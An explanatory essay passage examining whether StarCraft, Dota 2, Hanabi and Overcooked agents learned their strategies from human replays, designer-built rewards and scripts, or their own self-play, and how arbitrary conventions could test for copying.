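Reinforcement learning alone reached 149 Elo points and imitation alone reached 936. The full combination reached 1,540, which is 455 more than the sum of the separate scores. Elo points can't simply be added as amounts of skill, but the gap illustrates how much the two methods depended on each other.

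The agent without human data scored lower than the Very Easy bot against the same test opponents, so unfamiliarity with those opponents cannot be the main explanation for its low score. It may still have put the agent at a disadvantage. The opponents were 40 early players from AlphaStar's league, which had started from imitation, and 17 agents trained to follow strategies the developers had picked by hand, such as early flying units. An agent that learned only from its own games would find such opponents unfamiliar.

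The length of training is a bigger limitation. At the speed Vinyals and colleagues report, 10^10 steps take about 56 hours, a twentieth of AlphaStar's full 44 days. DeepMind wrote in its October post that there would be "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex game without some prior knowledge. That may be right, but a short run cannot establish it. David Silver, who co-led the project, said in January 2019 that an early version had beaten built-in bots with basic strategies after self-play alone. So how well an agent plays without human data apparently depends a good deal on how it is trained.

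The ablation also omits the exploiters. In a separate test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. These exploiters repeatedly restarted from an agent trained on human replays, and Vinyals and colleagues did not test exploiters that restarted from anything else, so part of this gain may also come from the replays.

The ablation's main limitation is that, like the match scores in Go, it measures how well the agent plays, not which strategies it uses. The agent trained without human data was too weak to be a useful comparison. If it never built air units, that might only mean it had barely learned to play.

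A better experiment would remove one strategy at a time. To test Vinyals and colleagues' example of air units, researchers could delete every replay that contains them, train a new imitating policy on the rest, and use only the remaining replays for the penalty and z. The agent would still learn from people how to run an economy and fight on the ground. If it never discovered air units, even after long training, while agents trained on all the replays did use them, then those agents' use of air units came from human data.

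### Did AlphaStar copy human habits?

AlphaStar could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map, whereas people have to use groups they have assigned to keys. It could also aim more precisely than people can at places outside its camera view. Vinyals and colleagues write that, "because of the human prior", the agent did not seem to exploit these abilities in practice.

If the developers are right, AlphaStar inherited a limitation from human players. Humans never perform such actions, so the replays contain no examples, the imitating policy seldom tries them, and the KL penalty discourages them. But the developers offer no experiment to support this explanation, and their evidence that the abilities went unused is the judgment of Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked on the project. The abilities may also have gone unused because they weren't very useful. To find out,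 researchers could train agents with weaker KL penalties and count how often they select scattered units.

Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, studied 90 of AlphaStar's published games and argues that it benefited from inhuman control. In one game, small attackers swarmed over AlphaStar's workers. A person would probably have retreated, because it is hard to click on the right unit in an overlapping crowd. AlphaStar fought back, pulled out each injured worker and lost none. It did this within the camera view, so the example is compatible with the claim that AlphaStar left its other special abilities unused.

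Redundant clicking is a more promising sign of copying, because people have an obvious reason to do it and a program gains little from it. People often give the same order several times, partly to keep their hands warmed up for the next battle. In 2019 Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had picked up this habit. In Boing Boing's summary of his argument, DeepMind could not train the habit away and had to loosen the limit on the agent's speed, and AlphaStar then used the extra speed for bursts of superhuman control. *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion of Pietikäinen's article, cites his figures of more than 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second.

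DeepMind agreed that the agent copied human clicking. Oriol Vinyals, the project's other leader, said in January 2019 that imitation often made the agents "spammy", for example in repeating orders to move. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement published that month, also attributes the agent's low action rate partly to learning from human replays. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its professional opponents. A clarification added five days later acknowledged that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals.

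The rest of Pietikäinen's argument is weaker. Vinyals said that the speed limits came from statistics on human players, not from any difficulty in removing the habit of redundant clicking. Those statistics would have included people's redundant clicks, so an agent that wasted fewer clicks could perform more useful actions than a person under the same limit. DeepMind could also have deleted redundant clicks from the replays or penalized the agent slightly for each one.

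Boing Boing's *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all* quotes Vinyals as saying that early agents with very low speed limits "did not micro at all", meaning they did not control individual units in battle. Perhaps clicks copied from human replays used up their allowed actions, as Pietikäinen's argument would predict. But an agent allowed very few actions might neglect individual units anyway, because building an army matters more.

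The October version had a stricter limit of 22 actions in any five seconds and still reached Grandmaster, the highest league. Its clicking also looks much less wasteful. Liu found that in its Protoss games, AlphaStar averaged 200 actions per minute, of which 182 (about 91 percent) were effective. Its human opponents averaged 247, of which 154 (about 62 percent) were effective.

The human habit may be missing because of AlphaStar's interface rather than because reinforcement learning removed it. A person selects a unit and then gives it an order, while AlphaStar does both in one action. Han and colleagues built agents with each arrangement and found that only about half of an imitating agent's actions were effective when selection was a separate action, compared with 80 to 85 percent when one action combined selection with the order.

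The right comparison is between AlphaStar Supervised and the final AlphaStar, because both used the same interface. Both also played on the public game server, and DeepMind released the recordings. If the final version repeated itself much less often than AlphaStar Supervised, reinforcement learning probably removed the habit. If they repeated themselves equally often, the interface would account for most of the difference between AlphaStar and human players.

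### Which strategies did AlphaStar find itself?

DeepMind's January announcement describes how strategies in the league changed. Early agents favored risky surprise attacks, such as building cannons near the opponent's base. Later agents built more workers than usual to strengthen their own economy, or sacrificed two Oracles (flying units) to disrupt the opponent's economy. DeepMind wrote that some new competitors used "entirely new build orders", and the announcement's charts show that the mix of units changed greatly over two weeks.

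The changing mix shows that reinforcement learning altered how often the agents used different units, but not that they invented the strategies. AlphaStar Supervised could already build every unit in the game, and surprise attacks with cannons are a familiar human tactic. Many of the league's strategies could have been rare in AlphaStar Supervised and then amplified by reinforcement learning.

Some of AlphaStar's play came from its designers rather than from human replays. The January announcement says that an agent could receive an extra incentive to build a particular unit. One of the agents in the demonstration matches relied on masses of Disruptors, according to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*. Vinyals said that one agent in the league received twice the normal reward if it won after building at least one Disruptor. If this was the agent in the match, its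 heavy use of Disruptors came from the designers' incentive, not from the replays or its own search.

The exploiters provide stronger evidence of search. Vinyals and colleagues found that the exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main agents changed more slowly. About three million groups of three players in the league included an exploiter and formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle, with each player beating the next at least 70 percent of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. So the exploiters had found many specialized strategies that worked against only some opponents. But Vinyals and colleagues did not compare these strategies with the human replays, and since the exploiters kept restarting from the imitating policy, some may have been specialized human strategies that the exploiters only had to refine.

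Professional players gave mixed accounts of how human AlphaStar's play was. TLO, who lost 5–0 to the January version, said it took well-known strategies and turned them "on their head". Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who also lost 5–0, was surprised by its "very human style of gameplay". Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said the October version's strategies and style were "entirely its own". Professionals are good judges of what other professionals do, but most of the October version's replays came from weaker players, so a plan that looks bizarre to a professional may be common among players in the top 22 percent.

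Building extra workers is a good habit to test because workers are easy to count. Researchers could compare worker counts at the five-minute mark in games played by humans at several skill levels, by AlphaStar Supervised and by the final agent. If only the final agent built so many, the habit would likely have come from reinforcement learning. If mid-level players also built that many, AlphaStar may have copied the habit from them and then had it strengthened by reward.

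The choice of human games matters here, as it does in Go after 2016, because human players can copy the agent. MaNa copied AlphaStar's constant production of workers in a live rematch in January 2019, and won. The October version of AlphaStar learned from replays of later releases of the game than the one used in the demonstration matches, so some players in those replays may already have been imitating AlphaStar.

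The finished agent seems to have used a narrower range of units than it learned from people. AlphaStar Supervised varied its play from game to game, but in the final version's ranked games, Liu found that most Protoss games featured the same two harassing units, Adepts and Oracles, and that 93 percent of Zerg games followed one plan, an early second base and then an attack with Ravagers. Han and colleagues found only four types of unit besides workers in the Zerg against Zerg games. AlphaStar may still have been original in when it attacked or how it moved its troops, which unit counts don't measure.

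The limit on speed also affected which strategies emerged, even though the human data did not change. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, an interviewee recalls that the agents had often relied on a single type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and that they became more varied soon after the restrictions took effect. Vinyals and colleagues similarly found that loosening the final limit made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting battles instead of exploring strategies.

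### Do other StarCraft agents depend on human data?

Han and colleagues, mostly at Tencent, tried to reproduce AlphaStar with far less computing power. Their agent, TStarBot-X, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map and learned from 309,571 replays. AlphaStar's whole league processed data about 50 times faster than TStarBot-X's, though it also had to learn three races and four maps.

They first copied AlphaStar's training method, including the imitation, the penalty, z and the exploiters. The agents grew stronger, but within five days the league was producing mainly five unit types, and the others gradually disappeared. An earlier 20-day attempt had much the same result. The imitation policy had learned from human games with many more unit types, so the agents had lost strategies they originally learned from people.

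Han and colleagues responded by adding more human knowledge. They tuned six copies of the imitating policy, each on replays that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers, and used these specialists as starting points for new exploiters. They also wrote rules for a few critical situations and penalized the agent for breaking them. Agents in the new league used a much wider range of units, and the main agent won 13 of 14 games against three strong human players.

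So the dependence on human data appeared again, and was greater with less computing power. But Han and colleagues changed several things at once, including how exploiters chose which earlier agents to continue from, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the variety came from the specialist replays alone.

TStarBot-X's hand-written rules show how hard it can be to infer a strategy's origin from an agent's behavior. When an opponent used Mutalisks, TStarBot-X produced large numbers of Hydralisks, which are strong against them. One rule told it to construct the building for Hydralisks, or a building called a Spire, after seeing enemy aircraft. An observer who didn't know about this rule might conclude that the agent had copied the response from people or worked it out through self-play. Another rule told it to make Overseers, which can detect hidden units, when the opponent was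 preparing Lurkers, which attack from hiding. In its one loss to a human, TStarBot-X had trouble with Lurkers, having learned that it needed Overseers but not how to use them.

Han and colleagues could trace another habit to an opponent in the league. For a time, the main agent built defenses against aircraft whenever its opponent blocked the entrance to its base, even if it had seen no aircraft. A strong exploiter was then blocking the entrance and following up with a fast Mutalisk attack. The habit would seem baseless to someone who had only the finished agent and not the league's records. Those records might also show whether the exploiter had started from the Mutalisk specialist. If it had, the defensive habit would have an indirect human source.

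TStarBot-X also shows that an agent can drift far from human play despite rewards for following it. As reinforcement learning continued, its opening build orders moved away from the human ones in z. By the end, giving it a different z hardly changed its strategy. When Han and colleagues kept the z rewards constantly active in a two-day experiment, the build orders stayed closer to human play, but the agent improved much more slowly.

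This result gives some support to a common criticism of AlphaStar. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* that its heavy use of human data made it more likely to imitate people than to explore new strategies. Their small reproduction does not test this, because its final performance was, in their words, "not ideal". In DeepMind's ablation, each additional use of human data made the agent stronger, but not necessarily more original. The two-day experiment suggests that, beyond some point, more pressure to follow people makes an agent weaker.

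## What did OpenAI Five find in Dota 2 without human games?

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play, starting from random weights, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It had no human demonstrations to copy, but its strategies could still have come from its designers, who rewarded many things besides winning, scripted parts of its play and chose the conditions in which it practiced.

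In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march along them. Heroes gain gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items. Towers guard the lanes, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. Players see only the areas near their own team's units and buildings.

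Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The agent played 80 percent of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. OpenAI puts the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months. Berner and colleagues report that the agent beat the champions, OG, by two games to none and then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. That figure counts abandoned games as wins, and excluding them lowers it to 99.0 percent.

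OpenAI wrote in *More on Dota 2* (2017) that it had downloaded 5.8 million expert games and saw imitation as one place to start with the five-player game. In June 2018, however, it wrote that OpenAI Five used no human replays (OpenAI, 2018). The expert games would have been excellent for checking which of the agent's strategies were new, but Berner and colleagues report no such comparison.

### What did the designers put in?

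The largest human contribution was the reward. These are some of its terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item guarded by the monster Roshan | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | That hero |
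| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | That hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Spending ten seconds in the wrong lane | −1.5 | That hero |

The designers adjusted these numbers in three ways. They subtracted the opposing team's average reward. A setting called team spirit, which rose from 0.3 to 1 during training, controlled how much of each hero's reward the team shared. They also reduced all rewards, except the reward for winning, by 40 percent for each ten minutes of game time, because heroes grow so powerful that the end of a game would otherwise have dominated training.

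The last adjustment also rewards the agent for acting early. A tower worth 2.25 at the start of the game is worth 1.35 after ten minutes and 0.49 after thirty. Like most reinforcement learning agents, OpenAI Five also discounted future rewards. With the final settings, the two effects together make the same event worth 22 percent less if it happens two minutes later, which gives the agent a reason to hurry that a player who cares only about winning doesn't have.

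Scripts bought items, chose which abilities to improve, decided which items to keep ready, and controlled the courier that carries items from the shop to the heroes, so a clever purchase by OpenAI Five was not its own discovery. During training, the designers varied the purchases by adding items according to how often people buy them for each hero. In an appendix footnote, Berner and colleagues call this the only part of the system that relied on data from human games, although another appendix describes the training as free of such data. The agent could not copy moves from these statistics, but they influenced which items it learned to use and play against.

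The final version played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. A strategy that worked well under these limits might fail against the missing heroes, and Irpan (2019) regretted that the small pool limited what people could learn from the agent. Its preferences among the 17 are also hard to interpret. Berner and colleagues explain that it rated the hero Earthshaker lower than people do because it had trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, so the low rating doesn't show that people overrate the hero.

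The designers also randomized some training conditions. At one stage, they noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. So they assigned heroes to random lanes and penalized those that left. They also randomized the health of the monster Roshan, because early agents always lost to it and learned never to approach it. If the final agent spread out across the map or attacked Roshan, these changes may partly explain why. An ablation of the lane assignments found little effect on strength in early training, but it did not compare strategies.

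### Could the agents learn with less help?

To test the reward, OpenAI removed every part of it except winning and losing. In the one-against-one game, the agent trained this way learned about ten times more slowly and reached the level of semi-professionals, below OpenAI's best bot.

Berner and colleagues ran a similar small-scale test in the five-player game, using the bare reward, which gives nothing for gold, kills or towers. The agent reached 155 on their rating scale, where random play scores 0, a bot with hand-written rules scores about 100, and the version that beat OG scores 254. It seemed weak at the beginning of games but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, so coordinated fighting does not require the extra rewards. Skill in the opening may depend on them, or it may only take longer to learn without them. The scripts apparently stayed in place, so the test did not remove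 all human help.

Creep blocking is a clearer case, because OpenAI trained one agent to do it and later saw another learn it unaided. At the start of a game, a player can walk in front of their own creeps to slow them down, so the first fight happens closer to their own tower. OpenAI trained the 2017 one-against-one bot to do this separately, with its own reward, because creep blocking happens before the opponent appears. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), said the bot had "learned the game from scratch by self-play". This was true in that the bot copied no human games, but people had chosen creep blocking as a skill worth learning.

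A year later, a member of the team left an agent training on the two-against-two game during a vacation and returned to find it had learned creep blocking without any special reward. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also reported that the newer bots had learned the skill on their own. So the later agent rediscovered creep blocking, while the 2017 bot had it by design, though the behavior would look much the same to a spectator. The evidence for rediscovery is an anecdote about one run, and OpenAI does not say how much longer than usual the run lasted.

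### Which unusual strategies could the designers have caused?

OpenAI Five's aggressive style came at least partly from a courier rule used in training. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, instead of sharing one that opponents could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers constantly delivered healing items, so heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI credits the extra couriers with producing the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle". The agent had trained with them for seven weeks when the designers removed them. It later learned to avoid fights when behind, but it still relied heavily on large group battles. The old rule may therefore have left a lasting habit, though the extra reward for early success also favors aggression.

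OpenAI Five's most discussed strategy was the early buyback. Players can pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, but people usually save this for critical moments later in the game. Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* reported that the agent surprised OG by buying back early to keep up the pressure, and Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* called the agent's methods unconventional. Player.One quotes a tweet from Greg Brockman of OpenAI about earlier test games: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose".

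The reward may explain the buybacks. If a buyback costs 300 gold, the agent earned up to 1.8 points when it gained that gold, and it keeps those points after spending the gold. The revived hero can immediately go back to earning gold and experience. Having fewer items hurts the agent only later, when rewards count for less. This fits Brockman's explanation, as reported by Player.One, that the agent favors short-term gains.

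A script may have contributed too. Hand-written rules controlled buybacks until December 2018, when the agent gradually began to take over the decision. Berner and colleagues also thank Adam Michalik for a "buyback saving strategy" but don't explain it. The press accounts don't establish whether buying back early helped the agent win, and Irpan could not tell whether it was useful or just odd. Researchers could test this by having two copies of the agent play each other, with only one allowed to buy back early.

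OpenAI did train an agent that could help separate these causes. After OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game. Rerun never had extra couriers or scripted buybacks, but it was rewarded for gold, towers and the rest. After two months it won more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five. If Rerun also attacked constantly and bought back early, neither habit needed the old courier rule or script. Berner and colleagues compare the two agents' strength but not how often they used these strategies.

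Several smaller oddities also have possible explanations in the design:

- **Using up items quickly.** People tend to save healing items and powerful abilities for a better opportunity, while the agent used them readily. For much of the game, a script replaced each consumable item as soon as the agent used it, so saving one had little value. No script renewed the abilities, but the reward's preference for early results could have encouraged their use.
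- **Giving support heroes early gold.** Human teams usually give these heroes the lowest priority. The reward paid the same for a unit of gold whichever hero collected it.
- **Selfless teamwork.** The commentator William "Blitz" Lee said the agent felt like "five selfless players". With team spirit at 1, the heroes share every reward and penalty equally, so a hero's own death costs it no more than a teammate's.
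- **Dropping wards in strange places.** Wards are items that reveal part of the map. According to OpenAI (2018), the agent often dropped them in the direction it was walking. One output of the network chose the target for both walking and placing wards, and OpenAI suspected that it had mainly learned walking. The designers then split it in two.

Explanations of this kind are easy to invent. For example, The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) described the agent lingering outside the lair of the monster Roshan during a loss. The agent may have been checking whether Roshan was weak, since training had given the monster random amounts of health, but it had no need to check if it already received Roshan's maximum health as an input, as the final agent did. It may also have been waiting for Roshan to return, since the designers added information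 about the timing of that return only six weeks later. Both explanations are guesses based on a reporter's description of one match.

### Which strategies have no obvious human cause?

The best candidate from the five-player game is a trade of "safe lanes", where each team's heroes can collect gold in relative safety. In June 2018 OpenAI saw the agent repeatedly give up its own safe lane to control the opponent's. Blitz said he had learned this only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him. The reward for a tower is the same in every lane, so it does not favor the trade. The random lane assignments may have helped by making the agent practice unusual arrangements, but they did not favor this one. Professionals already used the strategy widely, so the agent rediscovered it.

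The agent also came to concentrate gold and other resources in its strongest heroes, as people do. This is more informative than its earlier habit of giving support heroes a generous share, because the reward for gold did not favor any hero. The agent apparently learned that a team wins more, or earns more later, when the right heroes have more gold.

In other cases, the agent's behavior went against part of the reward. Just before a match in 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one bot started losing a lot of health in the first minutes of its games. OpenAI first suspected a fault, then realized that the bot was baiting copies of itself into attacking. The bot earned points for health, so this part of the reward discouraged the trick. With more self-play, the bot learned to counter the trick. People also bait opponents, and a professional had beaten an earlier version of the bot that way two days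 before, but OpenAI describes no attempt to teach the bot to do it.

The final OpenAI Five was also unusually willing to attack with badly wounded heroes. The reward for health makes this more surprising, because it should make wounded heroes more cautious. The agent loses about 0.56 points when a hero falls from full to half health, but about 1.44 when it falls from half health to zero, plus another point for the death. Gold and experience from a kill could outweigh these losses. The agent also moved heroes between lanes much more often than people do, even though it was trained with penalties for leaving a lane. Both observations are informal. Berner and colleagues summarize the kinds of comments human players made, and they warn that the agent's style is hard to analyze rigorously and was probably influenced by the reward.

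The strongest sign of discovery is a trick that OpenAI's staff did not understand. SumaiL, a top one-against-one player, noticed that the 2017 bot cast certain spells out of its opponent's sight. A magic wand, an item that restores health, gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, so casting out of sight keeps the opponent's wand weak. OpenAI had not known this rule, so it could not have deliberately rewarded the trick. But three days earlier, after the bot lost to a player who bought a wand early, OpenAI had added that purchase to the bot's training games. This human input may have made the trick worth learning.

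Other players may have known the trick even though OpenAI didn't, so it wasn't necessarily novel. A semi-professional tester learned another strategy from the same bot and used it to surprise the professional Arteezy, who recognized it as uncommon but recalled that one opponent had used it before. Human games from after August 2017 can't show whether people knew a strategy before the bot used it, because dozens of professionals practiced against the bot and, according to Blitz, everyone adapted to its faster style.

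### When did the agent's plans appear?

Researchers can look for signs of strategies inside the network instead of judging them from games. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained probes (which they called decoders) on the agent's memory, the internal state it carries from one moment to the next. The decoders predicted whether a hero would soon destroy a building, reach a place, kill or die. They also predicted future gold, a hero's wealth relative to teammates, and which team would win.

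To train a decoder, they had to label each moment of a game with what happened later. For an event such as a tower's fall, the label was 1 just before the event and shrank by a factor of 1 − 1/900 for each earlier step. The agent took 7.5 steps a second, so the label was 0.78 thirty seconds before the fall and 0.47 ninety seconds before. If x(t) is 1 when the event comes next and 0 otherwise, the rule is

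y(t) = the larger of x(t) and (1 − 1/900) × y(t + 1)

For rewards that could occur repeatedly, such as those for kills, they added future amounts together instead of taking the larger value.

The agent trained on 34-second pieces of games, so the outcome often came after a piece ended. In that case, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the piece served as the label, and accurate information gradually spread back from later pieces to earlier ones. Berner and colleagues add that training the decoders did not change the agent's memory, except for a slight influence from predicting the winner. The decoders therefore mostly read information that was already there.

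Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play, using memory states from different points in training. They measured recall, the share of real events that a decoder predicted, and an F1 score, which also counts false alarms. The decoders predicted the agent's own attacks on buildings best at about version 10,000 of the network, while their predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the last version, 56,000. With later versions, the decoders also made correct predictions further in advance.

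In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. They then predicted an attack on towers inside the enemy base 29 seconds before it began. In the second game, they predicted that the agent would attack a tower in OG's base, but stopped predicting this when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

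The decoders found information about the future, but that information isn't necessarily a plan. A spectator who sees five healthy heroes near a weak tower can also predict an attack. Raiman and colleagues don't report a comparison with a decoder that sees only the current state of the game. Such a comparison would show how much the agent's memory adds. A stronger test would be to change the memory and see whether the heroes went somewhere else.

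Raiman and colleagues also compared how the network represented pairs of actions with similar functions in the game. At first, the representations in these pairs were no more alike than in any others. They became noticeably more alike by about version 5,000, and the similarity leveled off around version 30,000. The network learned these similarities during training, since nobody had labeled the pairs. But the researchers chose the pairs because they already knew the actions were similar, so the result cannot reveal a novel strategy.

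Tracking a plan across saved versions of the agent shows roughly when the agent learned it, but not why. Suppose information about tower attacks is absent at version 1,000 and clear at version 10,000. The same change would appear whether the agent discovered that destroying towers wins games or learned to collect the points its designers attached to towers.

The ability to predict further ahead has a similar problem. According to Berner and colleagues, the versions up to 56,000 came from Rerun. At about version 23,000 of that run, the designers extended the period over which the agent took future rewards into account from three minutes to six. Later versions may have planned further ahead because of this change, more practice, or both. A fairer test would apply the same decoders to saved versions of an agent rewarded only for winning. If information about tower attacks appeared there too,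 the agent would have learned to plan them without points for towers.

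## Can arbitrary conventions show that an agent learned from people?

An agent that plays a strong tactic may have copied it from people or found it alone. Arbitrary conventions could distinguish these explanations better than strong tactics do. A convention is a choice that works because everybody makes the same one, such as driving on the left. Driving on the right would work just as well, so an agent trained alone has no reason to prefer the side that local people use. The café players' habit of always taking one counter from eight is also arbitrary.

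### How strong is the evidence from a match?

Suppose a game needs three conventions, each with four equally good options, and all human players choose the same option for each. An agent trained alone matches the human choice on any one convention with probability 1/4, and on all three with probability 1/64. An agent that copied people and kept their conventions matches all three. If copying and training alone were equally likely beforehand, a full match raises the probability of copying from 50 percent to 64/65, or about 98 percent. A matching move in Go raised that probability to at most 53 percent.

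The 1/64 figure assumes that the options are equally good, the conventions are independent, and neither the game nor the training method favors the human options. If one option is slightly better, any good learner may find it. If choosing one convention settles the other two, the chance of a full match is 1/4. If training leads to each human option 70 percent of the time, the chance is 34 percent.

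Researchers can check for such biases by training several twins from scratch and counting how often they choose the human options. This takes many runs, because even if none of 20 twins matches all three conventions, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. Researchers should also choose the conventions before looking at the agent. Among 20 conventions with four options each, an agent trained alone will match five on average, and those five would look like overwhelming evidence of human data if the other 15 were not reported.

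The surest way to know that options are equally good is to find an exact symmetry in the rules. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses one from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited number of hints to reveal the color or rank of a partner's cards. They try to build five stacks, one per color, for up to 25 points. Swapping the colors leaves the game unchanged, so any convention that gives red a special meaning has exact equivalents in the other colors.

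However, color and rank hints are not interchangeable, even if they seem equally good ways to tell a partner to play a card. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that agents trained with Hu and colleagues' method tend to settle on rank hints. To get an agent that mainly used color hints, the researchers had to give it an extra 0.25 points for each one. So if people also preferred rank hints, an agent's sharing that habit would be weak evidence that it had copied them. Someone who didn't know about the bonus might also wrongly conclude that the color-hinting agent had learned its habit from human games.

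### Do agents trained alone choose different conventions?

The argument works only if separate training runs arrive at different conventions. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) tested this in simulated traffic, where ten agents cross a grid and see only the nearby squares. Different runs settled on different sides of the road. When the researchers added a few recorded actions from an existing group to an agent's training, the agent learned that group's convention. In another of their games, self-play very rarely found the existing group's convention, so a match there would be stronger evidence of learning from the group than if self-play were equally likely to find each convention.

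Hu and colleagues found the same variety in Hanabi. They trained 12 agents by self-play and paired them with each other, a test called cross-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with the others. In one pair, an agent used a certain color hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-Play shuffles the colors separately for each player during training, so a private code based on particular colors stops working. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32. Adding a task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable raised it to 22.07.

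In a simple coordination game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, and separately trained agents usually choose different ones. Other-Play agents choose the tenth because it is the only lever with a different value. People might choose it for the same reason, so an agent could make the same choice without having learned it from them.

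### Do failures with human partners come from clashing conventions?

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering onion soup. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained two imitators, each on half of the games. Some of the agents trained with one imitator as a partner, and all of them were tested with the other.

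Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test partner. Agents that had practiced with the human imitator did much better. The pattern was weaker with 60 real people, perhaps because people adapted to their partners. Agents that practiced with the imitator did best in three kitchens and about as well as the best self-play method in the other two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the cooks can circle in either direction. For any given part of the task, self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues observed that people had no preferred direction, so an agent's direction can't show whether it learned from people, even though the two directions may be equally good. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested another agent with 25 people in the same kitchen. Only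 2,349 of 5,000 observations fit a specific convention with a probability above 50 percent. Researchers need to check that people have a convention before testing an agent for it.

Agents can also fail with strangers because they end up in unfamiliar positions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per kitchen in the usual way and ten more that started practice games from positions reached by different pairs of agents. No agent trained with another. In the largest kitchen, the second method raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140, which means much of the original failure was unrelated to conventions. In the ring, it raised the score from 96 to 198, but agents still scored 71 points less with strangers than with their own partners, the largest remaining gap of any kitchen. The choice of which way to go around the ring may account for part of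 that gap.

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens that require conventions. In some, only one cook can see the recipe and must communicate it to the other. Self-play agents invented signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. In one such kitchen, they scored 154 with partners they had trained with and −55 with unfamiliar ones. Practice from varied positions raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17. These tests paired AI agents with each other. If groups of people settled on shared signals in the same kitchens, researchers could check which agents had copied them.

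### Does playing well with people show that an agent copied them?

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi once with an Other-Play agent and once with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, though neither agent had learned from human games. The researchers say one of their Other-Play agents uses hints in a way that is unusual among experienced players but easy to understand. A person can cooperate with an agent that has different habits if its actions make sense.

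*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods. Its test partners learned from 101,096 two-player games from an online community with its own established conventions, then improved through reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from how humans play. The agents under test could use only 1,858 of those games.

| Agent | Human games | Score with human-like partners | Error in predicting human moves |
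|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Trained as partner to an imitator | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation, then penalized self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The best partner had seen no human games and was trained with a method that discourages private codes, while the worst was an imitator that had learned only from human games. Imitators trained on few games often make fatal mistakes in positions they haven't seen, so the low score reflects weak play rather than unfamiliar conventions. Predicting human moves is a better sign of copying, since the imitator did best at it. But an agent can depend on human games and still predict human moves badly, as the agent trained to partner an imitator did.

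Dizdarević and colleagues also tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 and found that describing the community's conventions in its instructions raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91, though over only 100 games. A language model can therefore follow a human convention because its instructions describe it, without having learned it in training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more controlled game, a miniature Hanabi with payoffs adjusted so that two conventions earn the same and a safe option remains. If language models consistently preferred one convention, researchers could swap the names of the actions to see whether the preference came from the wording.

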